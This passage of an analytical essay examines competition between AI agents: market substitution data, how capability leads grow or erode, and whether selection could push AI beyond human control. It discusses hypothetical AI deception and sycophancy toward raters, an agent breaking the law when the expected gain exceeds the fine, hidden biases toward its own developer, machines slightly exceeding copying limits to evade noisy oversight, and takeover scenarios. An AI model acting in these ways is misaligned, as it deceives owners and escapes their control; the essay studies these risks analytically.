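| Agent A | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A and B each have 100 hours of running time a day. If both divide their time equally between the two jobs, they produce 550 contracts and 1,500 descriptions in total. If B instead does only descriptions, it produces 1,000. A can then spend 55 hours producing the same 550 contracts and 45 hours producing 900 descriptions, for a total of 1,900 descriptions. They gain 400 descriptions because B has a comparative advantage in them, meaning that it gives up fewer contracts than A does for each description it translates.

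The argument assumes that B's 100 hours can't be transferred to A. This is true of people, since a slow translator can't give their working hours to a faster colleague. But if both agents run on the same rented chips, and each copy needs one chip, an operator can shut B down and give its hours to A. A then spends 55 hours on contracts and 145 on descriptions, producing 550 contracts and 2,900 descriptions. B still has its comparative advantage, but the operator has no reason to run it.

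B is safer if its hardware can't run A. An old laptop too small for A can still run B to translate descriptions, so B adds to the total output. An agent has similar protection if its licence covers only one machine or its owner refuses to rent its hardware to A. Older Claude models lack this protection because newer models can use the capacity that Anthropic frees by retiring them.

Even when the agents share chips, B can survive if it uses little chip time per task. Suppose a copy of A needs 8 chips and a copy of B needs one. An hour on one chip then produces 2.5 descriptions with A or 10 with B, and 1.25 contracts with A or 1 with B. The operator should now use A for contracts and B for descriptions. In this example, both agents have work as long as a copy of A needs between 2 and 10 chips. If it needs fewer, A takes both tasks, and if it needs more, B does. B's survival therefore depends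 on how much each agent produces with the resource they share, so comparing one copy with another can be misleading.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to cover an agent's costs. If descriptions sell for one cent each, B earns 10 cents an hour. If its chip costs 15 cents an hour, B's owner will shut it down, even though B is still *relatively* good at descriptions. A shortage of capacity may keep prices high enough for a while, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests that such shortages may limit how much of the market one provider can capture. But a shortage of chips that both agents can use also raises B's costs.

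### Which models take users from which

If two models occupy much the same niche, the arrival of one should reduce use of the other. Fradkin looked for this effect around three launches on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gained use quickly, with no visible drop in use of the models Fradkin compared them with.

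Demirer and colleagues, whose work supersedes Fradkin's, examined six model launches and found similar patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost exactly as much use as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained. Claude 4 Sonnet later took use from 3.7 in the same way, though substantial demand for 3.7 remained. Grok Code Fast 1, which was free on at least one popular coding app, won a large share within a week without changing usage trends for other leading models.

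A model's closest competitor may therefore be its own successor. A weaker model from another developer could be less likely to be displaced than last year's version of the strongest one, because customers who chose Claude for a particular quality are likely to find it in the next Claude too.

These comparisons probably miss some displacement. OpenRouter's daily traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, so a model could lose many potential customers to a newcomer without its own use falling. Demirer and colleagues' comparisons also cover only about 20 days before and after each launch, which is too short to detect customers who switch when they next rebuild their software.

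Lisk (2026), a student thesis titled *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, used a different method on newer data, from August 2025 to February 2026. It grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's cheap models, and estimated how a price change for one product affected use of the others. A 10% price rise for one product increased use of another by about 1.3% if both were open-weight or both closed, and by less than 0.1% if one was open-weight and the other closed. The first effect was about 15 times as large as the second, with a plausible range of 10 to 49 times.

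That suggests open and closed models have little niche overlap, which helps explain why both have survived despite a large price gap. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. But the thesis tested only one way of dividing the market, and dividing it by task might fit better. Open-weight models also aren't always the less capable ones.

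A stronger agent's owner can also enter a weaker agent's niche by lowering prices. In the pricing model behind the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, users who place a low value on AI take the cheap open model and those who value it highly keep the premium one. The premium firm does best by lowering its prices for the users in between. A cheap agent would then keep the users who value AI least but lose its better-paying customers.

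### Customers with several models, and customers who stay

Models of differing capability could coexist because each customer divides work among several models, or because different customers choose different ones. Fradkin found that all four of the popular apps he examined used a mixture of models. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, while the chat app Shapes Inc mainly used cheap, fast models. But an app's traffic combines the choices of many users, each of whom may rely on a single model, so these mixtures could have arisen either way.

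Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave one model over 90% of their model use, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Models therefore seem to coexist among these firms mainly because customers differ. A weak model that is every firm's second choice might get very little work.

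Some customers stay with an older model for months. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked OpenRouter users, grouped by the month they started using a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. The researchers think these users had found the first model that could do a job they needed, and then built their systems around it. Early starters may also be more committed users to begin with. And the measure counts anyone who returns, so a firm that has moved 95% of its work elsewhere still counts as retained.

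Older models also last longer in some kinds of work. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 almost as soon as each appeared, whereas trivia and marketing customers were slower to adopt the latest version of the model they used most. Even so, few models stay among the most used for long. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, but none of them existed in February.

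The surviving models are less capable than the best available, but they are improving. Over 2025, the benchmark score of the model that generated the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. An agent can apparently keep its customers while somewhat behind the frontier, but only if it keeps improving.

### Who is missing from the data

Most of this evidence comes from one marketplace, OpenRouter. MIT Sloan, reporting on research by Nagle and Yue, puts it at about 1% of global spending on running AI models. Its users are disproportionately programmers and young companies, and they are more likely than others to accept open models. Its data leave out people who use developers' own apps (such as ChatGPT), firms that buy directly from a developer, and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

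Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with under 15 billion parameters were losing share of open-weight use on OpenRouter, but warn that people often run these models themselves. Total use of small models could therefore be growing. OpenRouter's figures include very little of the use by people who choose small models for privacy or to run on local hardware.

The Azure data cover more established firms, but only those that chose Microsoft, and only the models it offered, which didn't include Anthropic's at the time. Some researchers also removed the models most likely to be struggling. Fradkin dropped those released before 2024, and Lisk dropped any that never reached the weekly top 30. These choices make sense for studying demand, but they leave out both weak models that survive on very little work and those that disappear.

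### Stable coexistence or slow decline

An agent that still has customers may have a niche, or it may be slowly losing them. Suppose a less capable agent, B, sees its share of translation jobs fall from 40% to 30% in six months. If B has a constant disadvantage of 1.7% a week, its share will keep falling. If its disadvantage shrinks as it becomes rarer and vanishes at a 25% share, its share will settle there.

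| Week | B's share in a slow decline | B's share with a stable niche |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 26 | 30% | 30% |
| 52 | 22% | 27% |
| 104 | 10% | 25% |

Stable coexistence and slow decline are hard to tell apart until the second half of the first year, and by then B's developer may have retired the underlying model. In the meantime, the most useful measure is B's growth relative to A's at different shares. Under stable coexistence, B should do relatively better as it becomes rarer, and should grow if its share falls below 25%. In a slow decline, B's share keeps falling however small it gets.

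A steady share isn't enough to establish stability. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues described an "equilibrium" in which open-weight models had roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. In Demirer and colleagues' figures for the same year, the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then returned to 25% in December. In a later snapshot, the investor Tunguz put it at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as either open-weight or closed. New launches drove much of this movement, so it doesn't show whether any existing model had a stable niche. Leadership also changes often among closed models, and the OECD notes the same of language models generally.

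Figures on new customers would help more. If B survives only because old customers haven't got around to leaving, it should attract few new customers or lose them quickly. GPT-4o mini's history on OpenRouter resembles this. Aubakirova and colleagues found that users who started in July 2024 stayed, while all later groups left quickly. By contrast, some people who had left DeepSeek's models came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives. One would expect this if DeepSeek's models suited some work better than their rivals did.

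Researchers would also need to separate the jobs by type and track which agent gets them as A's price changes. If B keeps its easy jobs after A becomes cheaper, B's niche doesn't depend only on price. Researchers could use outages to distinguish customers who prefer B from those who use it out of habit. When B returns after a week offline, the first group should come back, while the second may already have settled on A.

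The most direct evidence would come from the invasion test. B's owner could cut B to a few copies in one marketplace, wait until A has taken over the work, and see whether B's numbers recover.

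## Whether a lead in capability grows or erodes

A niche protects a weaker agent only while the stronger agent's lead doesn't grow too large. If translation agent A's lead over B keeps widening, B will eventually lose its niche. If rivals keep catching up, B's owner may only need to stay in business until a better cheap model comes out.

### The feedback loop

The argument that leads grow has three premises:

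1. A more capable agent brings its owner more revenue or other resources.
2. The owner can turn those resources into computing power and research.
3. That research raises capability faster than rivals can copy it.

The higher prices that stronger negotiators got give some support to the first premise, though cheap agents have also beaten better ones. For AI developers, capability and money are less closely linked than they appear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that developers' revenue grows about threefold a year, but notes that outside investment pays for much of their spending. A lead can therefore attract investment before it attracts customers, but investors can also fund the developer in second place.

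The second premise depends on whether there is hardware to buy. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. But demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In a shortage, a leader spends some of its extra money on higher chip prices, but a rival with less money may get no chips at all.

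The third premise is the most disputed, because it compares two speeds.

### A model with two competitors

Let G be A's lead over B, in points on some capability test. Three things change it each month:

dG/dt = u + (b − m)G

Here b is the extra progress that each point of lead produces, and m is the fraction of the gap that B's owner closes by copying. The term u is any advantage that doesn't depend on the lead, such as having a richer owner.

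Suppose u is zero and A leads by 8 points. If b is 5% a month and m is 10%, the lead halves every 14 months. If we swap the two numbers, it doubles every 14 months.

Suppose A's owner is also rich enough to add 0.4 points a month regardless of the lead. With b at 5% and m at 10%, the gap settles at 0.4/(0.10 − 0.05), or 8 points. B's owner never catches up, despite copying a tenth of the gap every month. So a gap that stays the same for years doesn't show that imitation has failed or that the feedback loop is weak.

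A lead can also grow in points while staying the same in months. Suppose B copies everything A does four months late. If A gains 14 points a year, B is 4.7 points behind. If A's pace doubles, B is still four months late but 9.3 points behind, and it could lose its customers because of the wider gap.

The model leaves out luck. A developer that is behind can find a better method by chance and pass the leader in one release, and the same equation then favours that developer.

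### The case for lasting dominance

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of how being ahead can be an advantage. He used "increasing returns" to mean that a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies and two kinds of buyer. The buyers arrive in random order, and each kind prefers a different technology.

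For the translators, suppose half of buyers value A at $2 more than B, and the other half value B at $2 more than A. Each earlier customer makes an agent worth 10 cents more to the next buyer, perhaps because its glossaries improve. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, so its lead can only grow. Until then the lead is a random walk, and one agent gets locked in after about 440 buyers on average.

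In Arthur's model, chance determines which agent comes to dominate, so a market can lock into the worse technology. The model therefore gives a reason to expect lasting dominance, but not always by the more capable agent. It also assumes that buyers choose once. Programmers who move to each new Claude model almost as soon as it appears don't fit that assumption, while firms that have built their systems around one AI model fit it better.

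In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. A holder who used them could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a government or an AI system.

Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly the leading system improves. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does much of this work itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If it then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, a developer four months behind has no time to respond, but the same gap hardly matters if the change takes decades. The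 leader might also use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up, which in the two-competitor model means pushing m toward zero.

Bostrom expected b to rise as systems took over more of the research, so evidence from a period of slow feedback can't refute that reasoning. One can accept the reasoning and still doubt that today's leads work this way.

### How rivals catch up

The cheapest way to copy a model is often distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. A's owner can forbid distillation or limit how many questions each customer may ask, but can't sell translations without showing them to customers.

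A lead can also erode as ideas spread through published research and departing staff. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

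A rival can sometimes close a lead knowing only that a capability is possible. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method in detail. In Epoch AI's table of scores, DeepSeek-R1 passed it 130 days later, with 139.7 points to 136.6. DeepSeek then released R1's weights, so others could have the capability without rediscovering how to produce it.

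Computing power is harder to copy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A rival with an equally good model would still need the hardware to run that many agents.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Through June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

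In an earlier calculation, a newcomer with a 10% weekly advantage took 92 weeks to go from 1% of copies to 99%. At the median rate, the top model would change about 13 times in that period, or roughly once every seven weeks. In seven weeks the newcomer would reach only 2% of copies. To reach 99% by then, its numbers relative to the incumbent's would have to grow 3.7-fold every week. A model therefore rarely stays the best long enough to drive out a rival, unless customers switch very quickly.

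These figures count models, though, and a developer's new model can overtake one of its own. Epoch AI's later table, which also gives developers and release dates, shows 17 changes of leading model between GPT-4's release and June 2026. In eight of them, OpenAI replaced one of its own models, and in the other nine the lead passed from one developer to another. OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time from the day GPT-4 lost it until 9 June 2026.

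| Developer in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |

Anthropic took the lead again on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. A 200-day lead would take the newcomer with the 10% weekly advantage from a 1% share to about 15%. That is a much more serious threat than a seven-week lead would be, provided customers stay with the developer from one model to the next.

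Some of the changes in the lead may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, both far inside the margin of error. If we dropped such cases, OpenAI's runs in the lead would be longer.

The economist DeLong draws a different conclusion from the same index in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the top model's lead over the other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But the ECI has no natural zero. A 5-point lead is 5% of 100 and 3.3% of 150, so the percentage shrinks as scores rise even when the lead stays the same. Gaps in points or months are more reliable measures.

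### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are a good test of imitation, since anyone with suitable hardware can run one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

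The four-month figure depends on a generous test that counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of resampled scores. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the older model's, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

Other measures put the lag in roughly the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14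 months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would make distillation harder and its lead look smaller than it was.

More recent scores suggest that the gap has narrowed somewhat. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's later table, about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. One release isn't enough to show a trend, but these figures seem to fit the case in which the gap settles better than either of the others. Followers have copied fast enough to stay within months of the frontier, and the leaders have kept advancing.

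Whether the remaining lag matters depends on the job. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

Bostrom's scenario requires AI systems that substantially accelerate AI research. Public benchmarks can't show whether that is happening, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so most of the evidence comes from the developers.

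In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this self-reported measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. That share was under 1% in February. Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it.

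The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, which is different from how fast research goes. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude now leads used to take 26% of research time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help also cut the remaining time by a quarter, research would go 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has said it found no sustained doubling of its research pace, which is compatible with a large rise in the index.

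The slowest step in AI development limits its overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code. Access to chips may be another limit, because researchers who come up with ideas faster still need chips to test them.

Self-reports also vary in quality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement of how far Claude could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Outside measurements are scarce. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public Codex code and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. This suggests faster programming, but programming is only part of research.

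Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. (Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.)
2. How much more effective research effort becomes when AI gets more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get more efficient.

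If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no more people or chips. If it is below 1, the loop adds to progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

Researchers estimate from existing data that each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive to reach the threshold. Based on reported productivity gains, they roughly estimate the actual effect since coding agents appeared at 9%, which puts the loop's strength at about 9/15, or 0.6. They add that the effect seems to be rising and that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The 9% could easily be wrong because reported gains vary widely. In surveys, technical workers put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models.

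Their model describes AI progress as a whole and has no rival developers in it, but we can use it to compare two. Suppose both have the same computing power for training and neither copies the other, but one always has 10% more research effort apart from what AI adds. If the first of the three quantities is about 1, a loop of strength s eventually gives that developer an advantage in algorithmic efficiency of

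1.1^(1/(1 − s))

| Strength of the loop (s) | Advantage in efficiency | Lead in ECI points | Lead in time, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.6 | 2 weeks |
| 0.6 | 27% | 1.5 | 6 weeks |
| 0.9 | 159% | 6.2 | 23 weeks |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit | – | – |

At a strength of 0.6, the loop roughly triples the lead, which then stops growing. The lead stays finite even without imitation, because improvements get harder to find and the developer in front meets the harder ones first. But in the table, raising the strength from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the lead by four, and slightly above 0.9 the lead grows without limit. Several years of short leads are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the loop became 50% stronger.

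A loop above 1 might not help A win translation jobs, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that customers pay for, and the narrow skills could improve quickly while the broader ones don't. They also expect growth to come in spurts, because if training a model depends on two processes and AI speeds up only one, progress stalls once the other accounts for nearly all the cost.

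### Races measured in microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use programs to try to react to price changes before anyone else. When a share's price moves, an out-of-date offer may remain on the exchange for an instant, and the first program to reach it takes the whole profit. More than one firm still competes in this market, which suggests that a small lead in capability doesn't always drive out competitors.

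Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records from nine weeks in 2015. The records included failed attempts to trade, so they showed who lost each race to trade as well as who won. There was about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, though the average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change).

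Six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses. The market was highly concentrated, but the leading firms also constantly lost races to one another. The records don't show how many slower firms had already given up.

Several firms can survive if their reaction times vary enough from race to race. Suppose one firm is faster than another by 2 microseconds on average, but each firm's reaction time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 microseconds. The faster firm wins 61% of their races. In 500 races a day, the slower one still wins about 195, and it stays in business if those cover its costs. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 microseconds, the faster firm would win 99.8% of races, and the slower one would win about one a day.

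Losing one race also doesn't put a firm further behind in the next, and firms can buy speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that opportunities to profit from price differences between Chicago and New York lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. The firms had all paid to get faster, and a firm that stopped paying would soon have lost nearly every race.

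Translation agents would be in a similar position if buyers took new bids for every job and no agent won them all. B could then stay in business for years while slightly behind A, provided its owner kept buying improvements. If buyers instead signed long contracts with whichever agent was ahead at the time, the same small lead could determine which agents had work for years.

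## Whether competition can escape human control

If A takes most of B's customers, B's owner loses money but still decides how many copies of B to run, and can stop them all. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to wear down this kind of control until natural selection matters more than any owner's intentions in determining which agents survive. His argument has three premises:

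1. Populations of AI agents will meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition will lead developers and owners to give up control over their agents.
3. Selection will then favour selfish agents.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because other developers would build less altruistic agents that outcompeted the careful developer's.

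Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts as selfish AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Translation agent A can therefore be selfish when it wins work from a human translator, even if it does exactly what its owner asks. This makes the third premise easy to satisfy in a mild form, but evidence for that form doesn't establish the alarming one, which requires agents that deceive their owners, gather power or resist shutdown.

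### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich don't dispute that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks writes that AI generations could take minutes, so millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime.

That figure probably overstates the speed of selection in a market. A's owner could make a new version of A every minute, but would need results to know which version to keep. If it takes 1,000 jobs to tell two versions apart and A gets 800 jobs a day, each round of selection takes more than a day. Selection can go much faster inside a computer, where a program scores the versions, but a person has usually chosen how to score them.

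Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict which traits will win. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Populations near one corner are paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection, and others are marginal. Empires are marginal because one can outgrow its neighbours without having anything that clearly counts as offspring.

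| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian case | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and older, unrelated systems |
| Selection | Blind | Guided by people who can foresee some of the results |

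When AI agents can inherit traits from their rivals, a trait can succeed even if the agent that first had it does not. If one agent's owner can copy a rival's best feature within a month, the feature spreads while the rival gains little. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as this kind of copying becomes common.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because both satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They reply that he then predicts selfishness, even though selfishness is typical only of *blind* selection. The first premise can therefore be true without supporting the third.

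### Does competition weaken control?

Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed human instructions. After a year without serious mistakes, the company stops checking the advertisements and tells the AI to produce a campaign based on past successes. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to delegate lose business to those that do.

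He also expects agents with weaker constraints to have an advantage, because they have more options. Suppose A never breaks the law, and B breaks it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. Once in 100 jobs, either agent could save $20 by using a dictionary without a licence, with a 10% chance of a $100 fine. B does so and gains $10 on average, or 10 cents per job. If both agents otherwise make $1 per job, B's owner has 10% more to spend on new copies. Raising the fine to $300 removes this advantage, but B then obeys the law and earns as much as A, so it never falls behind as long as it estimates the risks correctly.

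This calculation assumes that customers treat the two agents alike. A publisher with confidential manuscripts might pay extra for an agent that would never sell them. If customers pay A 10 cents more per job for its stricter rules, B loses its advantage. Constraints can therefore help an agent survive, but only if customers can tell which agents have them.

Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines that neglect safety can lose their reputation and face large legal claims. Security failures at Pan Am before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Regulation and liability helped in both cases.

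AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or airlines. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich accept both differences but don't see why either would favour selfish agents in particular. An unsafe airline also endangers its own customers, whereas a reckless AI agent may harm people who never hired it. Those people can't make the agent less profitable by taking their business elsewhere.

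As historical evidence, Hendrycks notes that developers have already traded understanding of their systems for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted. This is good evidence that competition has reduced developers' understanding of AI systems, but weaker evidence that they have lost the power to decide which systems to keep. For displacement to escape human control, developers would have to lose that power as well.

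### Selection by breeders

Domesticated animals show why the difference between blind and guided selection matters. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Aggression was a disadvantage even though competition to reproduce could be severe. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By the same definition, animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral.

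Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated so far. People decided to build and release GPT-5. It didn't arise from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing against other language models. If developers and customers reject agents that show signs of deceit, deceit reduces an agent's fitness. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

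A domesticated agent isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their copying. Such systems would be dangerous because they did what the army wanted. Since an agent can do great harm without being selfish, proving that market selection won't produce selfish agents wouldn't prove that the agents it does produce will be harmless.

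An intelligent agent might also work out what its breeders reward and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent needs a selfish aim before it has a reason to hide one, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. The deception would also have to build up over many generations to count as Darwinian, with each generation slightly more selfish than the last and no effective response from developers. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

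The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. People can select for deception by accident, even if nobody, including the agent, intends it. Hendrycks points out that people reward AI systems for statements that those people believe to be true, which can favour systems that tell them what they want to hear. For example, customers who can't read Finnish may prefer an agent that produces fluent nonsense to one that admits it couldn't translate a passage.

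### A market with imperfect information

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models one way harmful traits could build up unnoticed. In its model economy, machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software has one setting, h, the number of copies the machine makes before it produces anything for people. The machine installs the same software in every copy. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

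Each machine lasts for one round of production, so it must make one copy to keep the population steady. Suppose there are 1,000 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units produces 4e / (1 + e) units of output. With 1,000 machines, each produces two units, its own replacement and one consumer good. This gives people as many goods as the economy can sustain. With 3,000 machines, each gets a third as much electricity and produces only its own replacement, so nothing is left for people.

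Ely and Szentes then ask whether a few machines with a different setting could spread. If buyers can see every machine's setting, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies. Their owners find it unprofitable to give them full power, so the machines don't spread, and the economy can go on producing goods for people.

If buyers can't see the setting at all, every machine gets the same price and electricity. Machines that make 1.02 copies outgrow those that make one by 2% per generation, so they go from one in a thousand to half the population in about 350 generations. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only more machines.

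The main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. The error in the signal is never larger than a. Normal machines make one copy, so their signals never exceed 1 + a, and a higher signal exposes an intruder. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the intruder, which is that all its copies are destroyed whenever its signal is too high. Its growth per generation is then at least

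h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. For a normal machine (h = 1) this equals 1. For a slightly higher h, the machine gains copies in direct proportion to the increase, while its risk of exposure rises much more slowly, because only errors very close to the maximum would expose it.

In the table, the largest possible error is 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer toward that limit.

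| Extra copies made | Chance of exposure | Net growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | +0.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |

A greedy machine fails, but one that is only slightly greedy spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect signal, however accurate. The only stable outcome in their model is again an economy that produces nothing for people.

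The theorem doesn't show how long this takes. The fastest-growing intruder needs about 1,400 generations to go from one in a thousand to half the population if the largest error is 0.1, and about 138,000 if it is 0.01. At one generation a minute, as with some machines that reproduce themselves, 138,000 generations take about three months, but for agents whose owners replace them once a year, they take about 138,000 years, which is too long to matter.

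The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to the limit were equally common, a machine making 1% extra copies would have a 5% chance of being exposed and die out. Buyers in the model judge each machine by its latest signal. If they could instead average the signals from 100 generations of the same line, a 1% excess would be much easier to detect.

Finally, nobody in the model can repair the software or build new machines with the right setting. Owners of AI agents can do both, and that is a large part of what makes the agents domesticated. The model is most relevant to small biases that owners might never think to correct. For example, an agent that chooses software for a company might slightly favour AI models from its own developer, and so help them spread without doing noticeably worse work.

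### Breeding for intelligence

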